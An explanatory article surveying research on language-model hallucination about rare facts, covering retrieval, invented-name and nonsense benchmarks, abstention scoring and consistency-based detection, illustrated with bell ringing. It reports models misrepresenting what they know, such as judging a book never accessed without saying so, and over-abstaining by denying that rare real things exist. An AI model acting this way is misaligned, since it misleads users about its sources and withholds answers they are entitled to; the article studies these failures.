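The "Log-Linear Law of Hallucination" comes from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It describes how a rare fact competes with a more common fact in similar wording, and it has no term for confidence. In their survey of long-tail knowledge, Badhe and colleagues summarise the law more broadly. They write that error rates rise linearly as a fact's popularity falls, while confidence doesn't fall in proportion.

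One of their illustrations is the phrase "Happy Groundhog", which should continue with "Day". If the training text contains "Happy New Year" much more often, the model may write "Year". To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues built artificial training sets out of random tokens, in which the common pattern outnumbered the rare one by anything from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. They trained models on these from scratch. With $P$ as the ratio of common to rare examples, the relative error rate followed

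$$R(P) = \alpha \log\!\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants that they fitted to the results. $R$ is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gives that answer to the common question, where it is right. Because of the logarithm, going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much error as going from 5:1 to 50:1.

The error rate also rose when the words that distinguished the rare question made up a smaller share of it. This is a problem for subjects like change ringing, where a long question in ordinary English may depend on one specialist word, such as "Minor".

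Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models made more of these errors, which seems to contradict the finding that larger models recall more rare facts. Both could be true, because a larger model may store more rare facts while a common pattern still overrides them. But Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the survey by Badhe and colleagues cites other research in which size protected rare knowledge. The Zhang result is therefore not enough to conclude that the largest current models are worse on niche subjects than small ones.

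### Why facts seen once matter

A mathematical argument also gives reason to expect errors on rare facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum error rate for a model that has only learned to predict text. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal training data, with $n$ documents drawn independently from one source. Each document states at most one such fact, and every statement is true. The trained model then generates statements without being asked a question.

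The first step is to estimate how often a new document would state a fact the model hasn't seen. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other training document. Each of these facts would be new to a model trained on all the other documents, so this share estimates the chance that a new document from the same source would state an unseen fact. If 200,000 out of a million training documents state a fact found nowhere else, about 20% of new documents should state facts that the model has never seen.

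The second step uses calibration, which here means that the model writes statements about as often as they occur in the source. If it gives each statement in a group a probability of one in a million, those statements each make up a millionth of the source on average. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would not be calibrated, because 20% of what the source produces is new. A calibrated model has to give roughly 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data.

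The last step is that the model can't tell which of the unseen statements are true. There are vastly more false lunches than true ones, so nearly everything it writes in that 20% will be false. With at least 99% probability, and on the assumption that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible hallucinations}} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

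With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points, so the minimum is 19.3% before subtracting the other two terms. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the third term lowers the minimum by only another 0.03 points. With 1,000 documents, 200 of which state a fact seen only once, the estimate of unseen facts is still 20%, but the last term is 22 points, so the formula gives no minimum above zero.

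The guarantee can also fail when a question has few possible answers. If a society was founded in one of 100 plausible years, there are 99 false statements for each true one, and the third term alone comes to about 300 points. A model that has never seen the year would still guess wrong most of the time, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem uses facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. It doesn't imply that models get those facts wrong. It gives an error rate for a whole class of statements without identifying which ones are false, so a developer could use it to set expectations for one type of fact, but not to score an individual answer.

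Kalai and Vempala say their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. They see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow from rules, which would include the rows of Plain Bob, or on facts that appear many times in the training data. Their result therefore doesn't explain why chatbots invent references to well-publicised articles. A model can also avoid errors by looking facts up or abstaining. Later training can make a model abstain more often, though somewhat less well calibrated, but developers who grade only for right answers will encourage it to guess.

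Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in the same mathematical setting, any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data can't remove these errors as long as the model keeps making such statements. But the result depends on an unusual definition of hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination even if it is true, including a correct row of Plain Bob that the model worked out for itself. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust unsupported recall, but not everything new that a model writes.

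### Answers that a model fails to produce

Models compute an answer in many layers, and the right token can also be detectable in the middle layers when the last layer ranks another token first. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such cases by giving 500 PopQA questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model did not rank the first token of the right answer highest, they checked whether its middle layers had favoured that token over the answers to other questions of the same kind.

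Ruscio and Thompson used three methods to read the layers. These detected the right token in 23–43% of failures, depending on the model and the method. A control trained on random labels flagged 10–15%, so part of the apparent knowledge is probably noise. All three methods picked out the same failures in only 10–16% of cases. They therefore claim only that a particular method can decode these answers, not that the model "knows" them.

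The researchers then strengthened the signal for the right token in the last layer to the level typical of the model's successes. The models now chose that token in 83–92% of failures but completed a right answer in only about a third. The researchers had to know the answer to know which signal to strengthen, so this method can't correct a chatbot or provide a reliability score for a question whose answer nobody has at hand.

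For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 cases where the model answered a question correctly in one format but not in another. When they copied the internal state from the successful version into the failed one, the correct first token ranked highest in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a different question. So a ringer who gets a wrong answer can't conclude that the model has learned nothing about the subject. Another wording might produce the right answer, but the ringer would then have two answers and no way to choose between them.

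### The law of a smaller place

The experiments above all used short factual questions, but niche questions usually need more than a name as an answer. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to real use, with 100 problems from an online legal advice forum. They removed any sign of location and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. In late 2024 they gave all three versions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the models behind popular chatbots. Each model had to answer the question, cite a law and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the cited laws and checked the summaries.

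| Place | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a major error | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

Many of the minor errors wouldn't harm a user. One answer about Los Angeles correctly said a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited the wrong subsection. The lawyers also judged the summaries of the law, not the advice, so 61% isn't the share of Sydney tenants who would have received bad advice.

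Only 0.5% of the laws the models cited didn't exist. Usually they named a real law and misreported what was in it. In Australia, 39% of their summaries of the Fair Work Act, which applies nationally, contained an error, compared with all 32 of their summaries of the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales.

Curran and colleagues suggest that laws covering more people have more web pages about them, and so appear more often in training data. They had no access to that data and present this as a conjecture. It fits the results for Sydney better than those for London, because England and Wales have about 60 million people, more than California's 39 million. How the law is organised could explain some of the difference. Most of the Los Angeles citations were to four large Californian codes, and a great deal has probably been written about each, while English law on the same problems is spread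 over many more acts.

The researchers also asked each question ten times and judged only the most common response. The more of the ten responses that matched it word for word, the lower the error rate, with a rank correlation of –0.89. This is promising for a reliability score, but the correlation compares error rates for groups of answers, so it doesn't measure how well repetition separates individual right answers from wrong ones.

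### Looking it up

The lawyers checked the summaries by finding the laws online, and a chatbot with web search could do the same. Such retrieval is the main remedy for errors about rare facts. In early experiments, Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, and the models did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones. When a simple search engine chose the passages, accuracy still improved at every level of rarity, and most of all on the rarest facts, although the search engine was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts.

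Retrieval can also spoil a right answer. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the single best paragraph that a search system found on Wikipedia and compared the results with its answers from memory:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

The net gain was seven percentage points. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it corrected a wrong answer, but in only 14% of those where it spoiled a right one. In the latter cases, an irrelevant paragraph had apparently overridden what GPT-3 had learned. The researchers got better results by searching only when the subject was unpopular. The best version of this approach reached 46.5% accuracy, about five points above any method that treated all questions alike.

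These systems date from 2022 and read one to three paragraphs. Current chatbots can run several searches and read whole pages, so the 10% in the table isn't a fair estimate of how often search misleads them. But the tests also favored retrieval, because every subject in PopQA has a Wikipedia page, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded any question with no relevant documents. Real niche questions often have no such page, so retrieval is likely to help much less with them.

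A chatbot also has to know what to search for. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical test in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even though the prompt described the patient's symptoms. A doctor who already suspected the right disease could look it up in a minute, but a chatbot that doesn't come up with the name may find only pages about more common diseases with similar symptoms. Badhe and colleagues also warn that search systems favour popular documents, that models struggle when their sources conflict, and that a change to a commercial search index can alter overnight what a chatbot is able to answer.

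ChatGPT dated the start of Ludgate's design to 1907, but this time the mistake came from its sources. According to Coghlan and colleagues, the same date appears widely on the web, probably because of a popular book. Ludgate himself wrote in 1909 that the machine had taken him six years, so he must have begun around 1903. Other web pages say he won a prize for his final-year project at Trinity College Dublin. In fact, the college created a student prize in 1991 and named it after him. Somebody misread a page about the prize, and other sites copied the mistake.

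A chatbot that searched for Ludgate today could find these pages and summarise them accurately. A reliability score based on whether the retrieved text supports the answer would have caught many of GPT-3's errors with irrelevant paragraphs, but it would rate 1907 highly because several pages give that year. To do better, the software would have to find the 1909 paper, subtract six years, and trust the result over the pages that give a different year.

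## Questions about things that do not exist

A chatbot that searches the web for Percy Ludgate finds pages about him, though some are wrong. But neither the web nor the training data contains anything about an invented person, so any specific detail in an answer about one must be made up. Researchers can therefore grade such answers without knowing the subject. A good response is to decline to answer or to point out that the person doesn't seem to exist.

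In the Conway Daily Sun, a researcher whose group is in Rochester, New York, describes asking ChatGPT for its favourite scene in the film *Good Will Hunting*, and then about "the scene with the Hitler reference". ChatGPT vividly described this scene, which does not exist. When the group asked five leading models about invented scenes in films and novels, it found that a model may repeat a false answer even after being challenged with facts. Vivid detail, like an expert's style, is not good evidence that a chatbot knows a subject, though it is fair evidence that a person does.

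### Making up 62,411 names

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measures how often models answer questions about things that do not exist. It uses tens of thousands of invented names, which software built from parts of real ones. To make a technical term, the software joined pieces of two words and put the result into an existing term. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event, a creative work or a place, it attached a less common name to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen then searched for every name in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, and removed any that appeared there. That left 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law and 25,510 names of events, works and places.

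A name's absence from Dolma doesn't prove that nothing has that name, especially if the name is newer than 2023. Readers can also guess what some of the medical terms would mean. A doctor could reasonably take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a rash caused by the drug levamisole, but a model that gave this explanation without a caveat would count as hallucinating. The results for events are easier to trust, because nobody can work out the date of the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" from its name.

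Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, none of them from 2026. Six small open models answered questions about every name, and the others got samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each answer abstained, and in a check on 120 answers it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The table gives the share of answers that treated the name as real, for 1,200 invented events, works and places:

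| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

Models differ greatly, and neither size nor maker explains the differences. Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had very different results, though both come from Google. In the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter model did much worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, giving a location for 36% of the invented names.

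### Asking whether it exists

The wording of the question made the most consistent difference. "Where did it take place?" implies that the event happened, while "Does it exist?" does not. With low reasoning, GPT-OSS accepted only 5% of the names when asked whether they existed, but gave a location for 80% when asked for one. Asking directly about existence helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal with technical terms. It accepted 3% of them as real, but explained 35% when asked what they meant. The direct question hardly helped it with events, works and places.

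A user can ask whether a thing exists before asking anything else about it. Chatbot software could run the same check in the background and lower the main answer's reliability score if the reply is no. This would take little extra computation, but a developer would first have to measure how often the model also replies no about real things.

Other remedies gave mixed results. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS, although the reasoning models as a group treated more invented names as real than the ordinary models did. Extra training on a subject helped MedGemma, a medical model, which answered as if the invented term were real 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. But it made SaulLM, a legal model, worse, raising the rate from 64% to 90%. A chatbot given extra training on bell-ringing texts could therefore be better or worse at noticing an invented method.

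Even an abstention can mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false claims about something related, such as a similar term the model offered instead.

They also noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because a search with no matches strongly suggests that the subject doesn't exist. They didn't measure this effect, and a search for something obscure usually returns pages about related subjects.

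In an amateur test from 2026, the tester told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that they were reading *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of a headmaster, and asked what it made of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities. The publisher had printed 2,000 copies, and the tester, who had bought one second-hand, could find no digital version. The model found school records online that put Fry in the cricket team in 1869 and 1870. It then called Winterbottom's assessment "slightly generous" and explained why a biographer might exaggerate, without mentioning that it had never had access to the text. The answers were similar at every reasoning setting. When the tester also asked for humility and no unsubstantiated claims, the model wrote at one setting that it couldn't open the book. At the others it mostly added words such as "tentative".

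This was one question about one book, so it can't establish an error rate. The tester was also the only judge, and kept the relevant passage secret for use in later tests. But the facts about the cricket team were real, and a score based on whether web pages support the answer would have given the model credit for them. The claims about Winterbottom's text had no source, so the software would have to score them separately.

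### Nonsense in correct jargon

A question can also rest on a false premise even when every term in it is real. Someone might ask how far to retune the bells before ringing Plain Bob Minor in a major key. "Minor" doesn't refer to a key here, so the question has no answer, but a model could easily write several paragraphs about tuning.

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench consists of 100 questions of roughly this kind. According to the project's page, *bullshit benchmark*, 40 are about software and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev used 13 techniques, including inventing a plausible framework and applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. Three models judge whether each answer clearly rejects the question, objects to part of it but still engages, or accepts it.

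In early 2026, Arena published the share of clear rejections for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 91%. The best models from other companies were Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 78%, xAI's Grok 4.20 with 67%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 48% each. Some models scored only 2%. All these companies have released newer models since, and the project's leaderboard has grown to 156 rows, so this ranking is out of date. The spread is still informative, because companies with similar resources got very different results. Arena concludes that developers can train a model to reject nonsense, and that this ability doesn't simply come with size or reasoning. For several model families, reasoning made the results worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they get, which is plausible but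 untested.

*BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the test confuses detecting nonsense with refusing in a particular style. A model that wrote "Minor doesn't refer to a key, but here is how ringers tune bells" might get only partial credit, although a learner could find that more useful than a flat rejection. The three judges agree on about 80% of outcomes. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the model that ranked first, but averaging the three judges' scores limits any favouritism. A more serious problem is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question, sensible or not, would score 100%.

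### Right, wrong and withheld

A fairer test needs real questions, some of which the model can answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test from the company Artificial Analysis. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The models can't search and are told to answer only if they are confident.

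One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly right, 28.0 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as withheld. The main score, now called the net score, develops an idea from SimpleQA, an earlier set of short factual questions:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

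Partly right and withheld answers count only in the total. If a model has a chance $q$ of being right, answering adds $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average, and withholding adds nothing. A model should therefore answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{withheld}}$$

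The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 80% means that the model gave wrong answers to 80% of those questions, not that 80% of its answers were wrong.

The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

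Any two of the three published figures determine the third and how many answers were wrong. The table shows these calculations for four models. The 2025 and 2026 rows come from different sets of questions, and the last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right, of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
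| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

Fable got more questions right than Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. When Fable didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, whereas Carbon usually withheld an answer. Readers therefore have much better reason to believe an answer from Carbon than one from Fable.

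The 2025 rows show why the hallucination rate can mislead on its own. Haiku withheld answers far more often than GPT-5 and had a third of its hallucination rate, but the answers the two models did give were nearly equally likely to be right.

Developers can evidently change this behaviour quickly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Carbon is only slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate is 11%. The change of questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

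Carbon's 93% would still be a poor reliability score for a ringer. It is the same for every answer, so it can't distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones. It also comes from questions on well-documented professional fields, asked with an instruction to hold back that few users would think to type.

### Refusing things that are real

A model that withholds an answer may be withholding a correct one, and these tests differ in how much they count that loss. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth. Argon's 4% hallucination rate also reflects withheld answers. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right and left about half without a full answer. The scores don't show how many of those it could have got right.

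Jung and Gonen examined this drawback directly by also asking about real names. The three models that most often abstained on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more than the other models on names that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Some of those abstentions were reasonable, since a question about where a scientific term was discovered may have no answer.

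Jung and Gonen then tried real names with no more than 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, abstention rates on these rare names correlated at 0.76 with the rates on invented names, compared with only 0.32 for common names. They welcome this because researchers can use invented names to study how models treat rare ones. It is discouraging for someone asking about a rare ringing method, because whatever made a model decline an invented name tended to make it decline a rare real one too. The correlation doesn't show that models declined both equally often.

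Bell ringing is especially prone to this problem because the real names of its methods look invented. Double Norwich Court Bob Major is a real method for eight bells, but its name could pass for one generated by Jung and Gonen's software. It is also one of the better-known methods, whereas little is written about many others beyond their entry in a list.

Suppose a learner asks about 100 bell-ringing methods, of which 90 are real and 10 are garbled or invented. A cautious model declines to describe nine of the invented ones and 54 of the real ones. If it would have described only a third of those 54 correctly, it withholds 18 right answers and avoids 36 wrong ones, so its net score improves. This caution probably helps a learner who can't check the answers but hurts a ringer who can spot a wrong one immediately.

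When the model declines to describe a method, it can say that it has no information about it, which is true in all 63 cases, or that the method does not exist, which is false in 54 of them. A learner could not detect either that mistake or an invented description. PhantomBench counts both replies as abstentions, so a model could do well on it by denying that rare things exist.

A chatbot can check whether a bell-ringing method exists by searching for its name in a published list. A small ringing society that never had a website may not be on any list, so a search for it would find nothing, just as a search for an invented society would.

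## Asking the same question several times

Someone who can't find a ringing society on any list can still ask the chatbot about it again. If the chatbot first dates the society to 1887 and then to 1903, at least one answer is wrong, and the user can see that without knowing anything about ringing. This check doesn't need an expert, so it could be used to score reliability in subjects where hardly anyone can mark answers. But it only catches mistakes that change from one answer to the next.

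### Why the answers differ

Chatbot software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% to the year 1887, 30% to 1891 and 20% to 1903. Two separate conversations will then produce the same year 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

A setting called temperature controls the randomness. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the probability of 1887 rises from 50% to 66%, and close to zero the model writes 1887 practically every time. A developer can make a chatbot more consistent by lowering the temperature, but this adds no information about the society to the model.

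The wording of the question and everything earlier in the conversation also matter, because they change the probabilities themselves. When O'Boyle asked ChatGPT about Percy Ludgate, it found no evidence that Ludgate had been an accountant, but quoted some as soon as O'Boyle told it that he had been one.

A model's own mistakes can have the same effect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this within long answers by open models. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, it was only 1.08 times as likely. Difficult topics could explain some of this, since a model would make several errors on them even if no error led to another. The effect remained in answers that contained both kinds of claim, but some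 parts of an answer can be harder than others, so difficulty could still play a role.

On one set of questions, about 11% of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of its answers and about 28% at the end. For the smallest model, the share rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model deteriorated faster but was still much more reliable at the end, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable goes too far.

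*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors are correlated whenever a model builds on its own earlier output. Repeating a question in the same conversation therefore doesn't produce an independent second answer. Starting a new conversation is better.

### Thirty-two versions of one question

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, tested the effect of wording almost on its own. They asked for the birth dates of 128 people from Wikipedia's lists for Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia. They applied five small changes to the request, such as writing "day" for "date", in every combination, which gave 32 versions. They set the temperature to zero or nearly zero.

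For each person, they calculated the probability that two of a model's answers, drawn at random, give the same date, using the same sum of squares that gave 38% above. If 24 answers give one date and eight give another, the score is 62.5%. GPT-4, which they queried in July 2023, had the highest average, 70.5%. Asking it one version of the question repeatedly at zero temperature would have made it look far more certain.

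The models were more consistent about more famous people. The correlation between consistency and the logarithm of a person's Wikipedia page views, averaged over all the models, was 0.72. GPT-4 was about 80% consistent for people whose English pages had around 100,000 views in five years, or 55 a day. Few people in change ringing are likely to be that famous.

GPT-4's dates were right 54.4% of the time overall, but 90.8% of the time when all 32 versions of the question produced the same date. Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave the same date every time for 20 people and was right about one of them. An "all answers agree" label in an interface would therefore have meant a 91% chance of being right for GPT-4 and a 5% chance for Falcon-7B. A developer has to measure how often consistent answers are right for each model separately, and probably for each kind of question.

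These are old models, and newer ones should recall more birthdays, but inconsistency hasn't disappeared. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) examined contradictory replies and found two recurring causes. Models gave different dates for the same event, and they answered "before" more often than "after". The bias toward "before" can make a model contradict itself without getting any date wrong, because it may answer "before" both when asked whether the first event came before or after the second and when asked the reverse.

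### Semantic entropy

Software can compare dates directly, but most answers are sentences, and two sentences can share no words and still mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore compare the meanings of answers. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

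The researchers first ask the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1. A second language model then sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "The society was founded in 1887" goes with "It dates from 1887". "It dates from the 1880s" goes in another group because it doesn't imply the exact year.

The last step is to measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

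$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose four of the ten answers give 1887, three 1891, two 1903 and one 1911. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230, or about 1.28. If all ten answers agree, the only share is 1, and the entropy is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | Share of the largest group |
|---|---|---|
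| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 70% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 40% |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 10% |

The main version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities. The version that only counts answers, as here, did about equally well, and it works on models whose token probabilities are not available to users.

Semantic entropy describes a whole set of answers, not the probability that a particular answer is wrong. 1887 and 1911 therefore get the same score, although one came up four times and the other once. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, which turns 1.28 into 0.56, but this doesn't mean that the answer has a 56% chance of being wrong. Entropy can also rank sets in an odd order. In the table, seven matching answers and three strays have a higher entropy than an even split, although a reader who takes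 the most common answer would probably prefer the first set. To score a single answer, the share of answers in its group may be the more natural choice.

### Right and wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic, with 400 questions from each. Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered them from memory. The average AUROC was 0.79, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.69, and asking the model to judge its own answer scored 0.70.

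A classifier that predicted errors from the model's internal state also scored 0.69, but it did worse on kinds of questions that weren't in its training examples. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an important advantage in niche subjects.

In a more recent comparison, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), repeated answers again did better than token probabilities. On one set of questions for a very small Llama model, SelfCheckGPT, which also compares several answers, had an AUROC of 0.80, while four scores based on token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.63. But SelfCheckGPT's calibration error was 29 percentage points, compared with only 16 for a sixth method, BSDetector, whose AUROC of 0.45 was worse than chance. SelfCheckGPT is still the better starting point, because poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination.

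Farquhar and colleagues came closest to a niche subject when they tested GPT-4 on 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. GPT-4 wrote their biographies, which contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them wrong. Software turned each claim into six questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers grouped these answers with the original claim, calculated the entropy for each question and took the average. Regenerating whole paragraphs wouldn't have helped, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their career.

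This separated true claims from false ones much better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The result is encouraging for other obscure subjects, but the test covered only 150 claims, mostly ordinary biographical details. Nobody seems to have tried the method on questions about bell-ringing methods.

Specialist vocabulary could lead the software to group answers wrongly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a satellite television service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The software put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. In bell ringing, "bell 1" and "the treble" are the same bell, and a grouping model that treated them as different would count two correct answers as a disagreement.

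A question with several right answers also produces high entropy. Someone who asks five times for a good method to learn after Plain Bob Minor might get five different sensible suggestions, and the entropy would be as high as for five different guesses at a date.

### Mistakes that repeat

A model asked ten times for the highest of six bells might answer "bell 6" every time, because it numbers bells from the lowest, as most musicians would. The right answer is bell 1, but the entropy of the answers would be zero, the same as if all ten were right. The experiments on knowledge overshadowing, in which common patterns displaced rare ones, give some reason to expect such mistakes.

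Answers can also agree because they are vague. GPT-5-mini's article dated its bell ringers' society to the "19th century", which is a good guess for almost any English society of this kind. Ten fresh answers might all repeat it, whether or not the society existed. Asking for the exact year would be a better test, because a model without the fact has to pick one of many plausible years.

When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the study, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident LLMs* describes repeated asking as a measure of the model's self-confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong.

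How common consistent mistakes are depends partly on how they are defined. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) starts with a wrong answer that the model gives when the most likely token is always chosen, then samples 15 more answers. It calls the error self-consistent only if all 15 have the same meaning as the first. This test is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time would pass it only about one time in five. But the researchers sample at a temperature of 0.5, which makes agreement more likely than at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

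Jacomy and Borra found that GPT-4 was wrong about 9% of the time when it gave the same date for all 32 versions of the question, and that Falcon-7B was wrong about 19 people out of 20. Birth dates should be a favourable case for repeated questioning, because there are thousands of possible wrong dates and no obvious reason for a model to repeat the same one. Results may well be worse for questions that depend on the special meaning of an ordinary word.

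Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy directly on false claims, which software had checked against the web, and separated the first false claim in a run from those immediately after it.

| Qwen3 model | Entropy, first false claim | Entropy, later false claims | Number of first claims | Number of later claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.26 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.30 | 0.20 | 737 | 2,754 |
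| 4 billion | 0.31 | 0.20 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.17 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, so a detector with a fixed threshold would miss more of them. There were nearly four times as many later claims overall, but the smallest model accounts for much of that, and the ratio for the largest is a little over two. The low values in every row are just as worrying, because most of these averages are below 0.33, the entropy of nine matching answers and one that differs, even though every claim is false. The models are small and this is one preprint, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots. But they suggest that low entropy is weak evidence that a claim late in a long answer is true.

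Rewording the question might expose some of these mistakes. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) describes recent methods that paraphrase a prompt and compare the results. If a model misreads "Minor" as a musical key, replacing the word with "on six bells" could change the answer, which would be a warning sign. If the model has learned the wrong convention for numbering bells, rewording the question probably won't change the answer.

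### The cost of ten answers

Ten answers take roughly ten times as much computation to generate as one, and the software then has to compare them. It checks each new answer, in both directions, against one member of every existing group, which means checking nine pairs if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ. Long answers take far more computation. At 18 extra answers for each claim, the GPT-4 biographies needed an average of about 130 extra answers each, before any comparisons.

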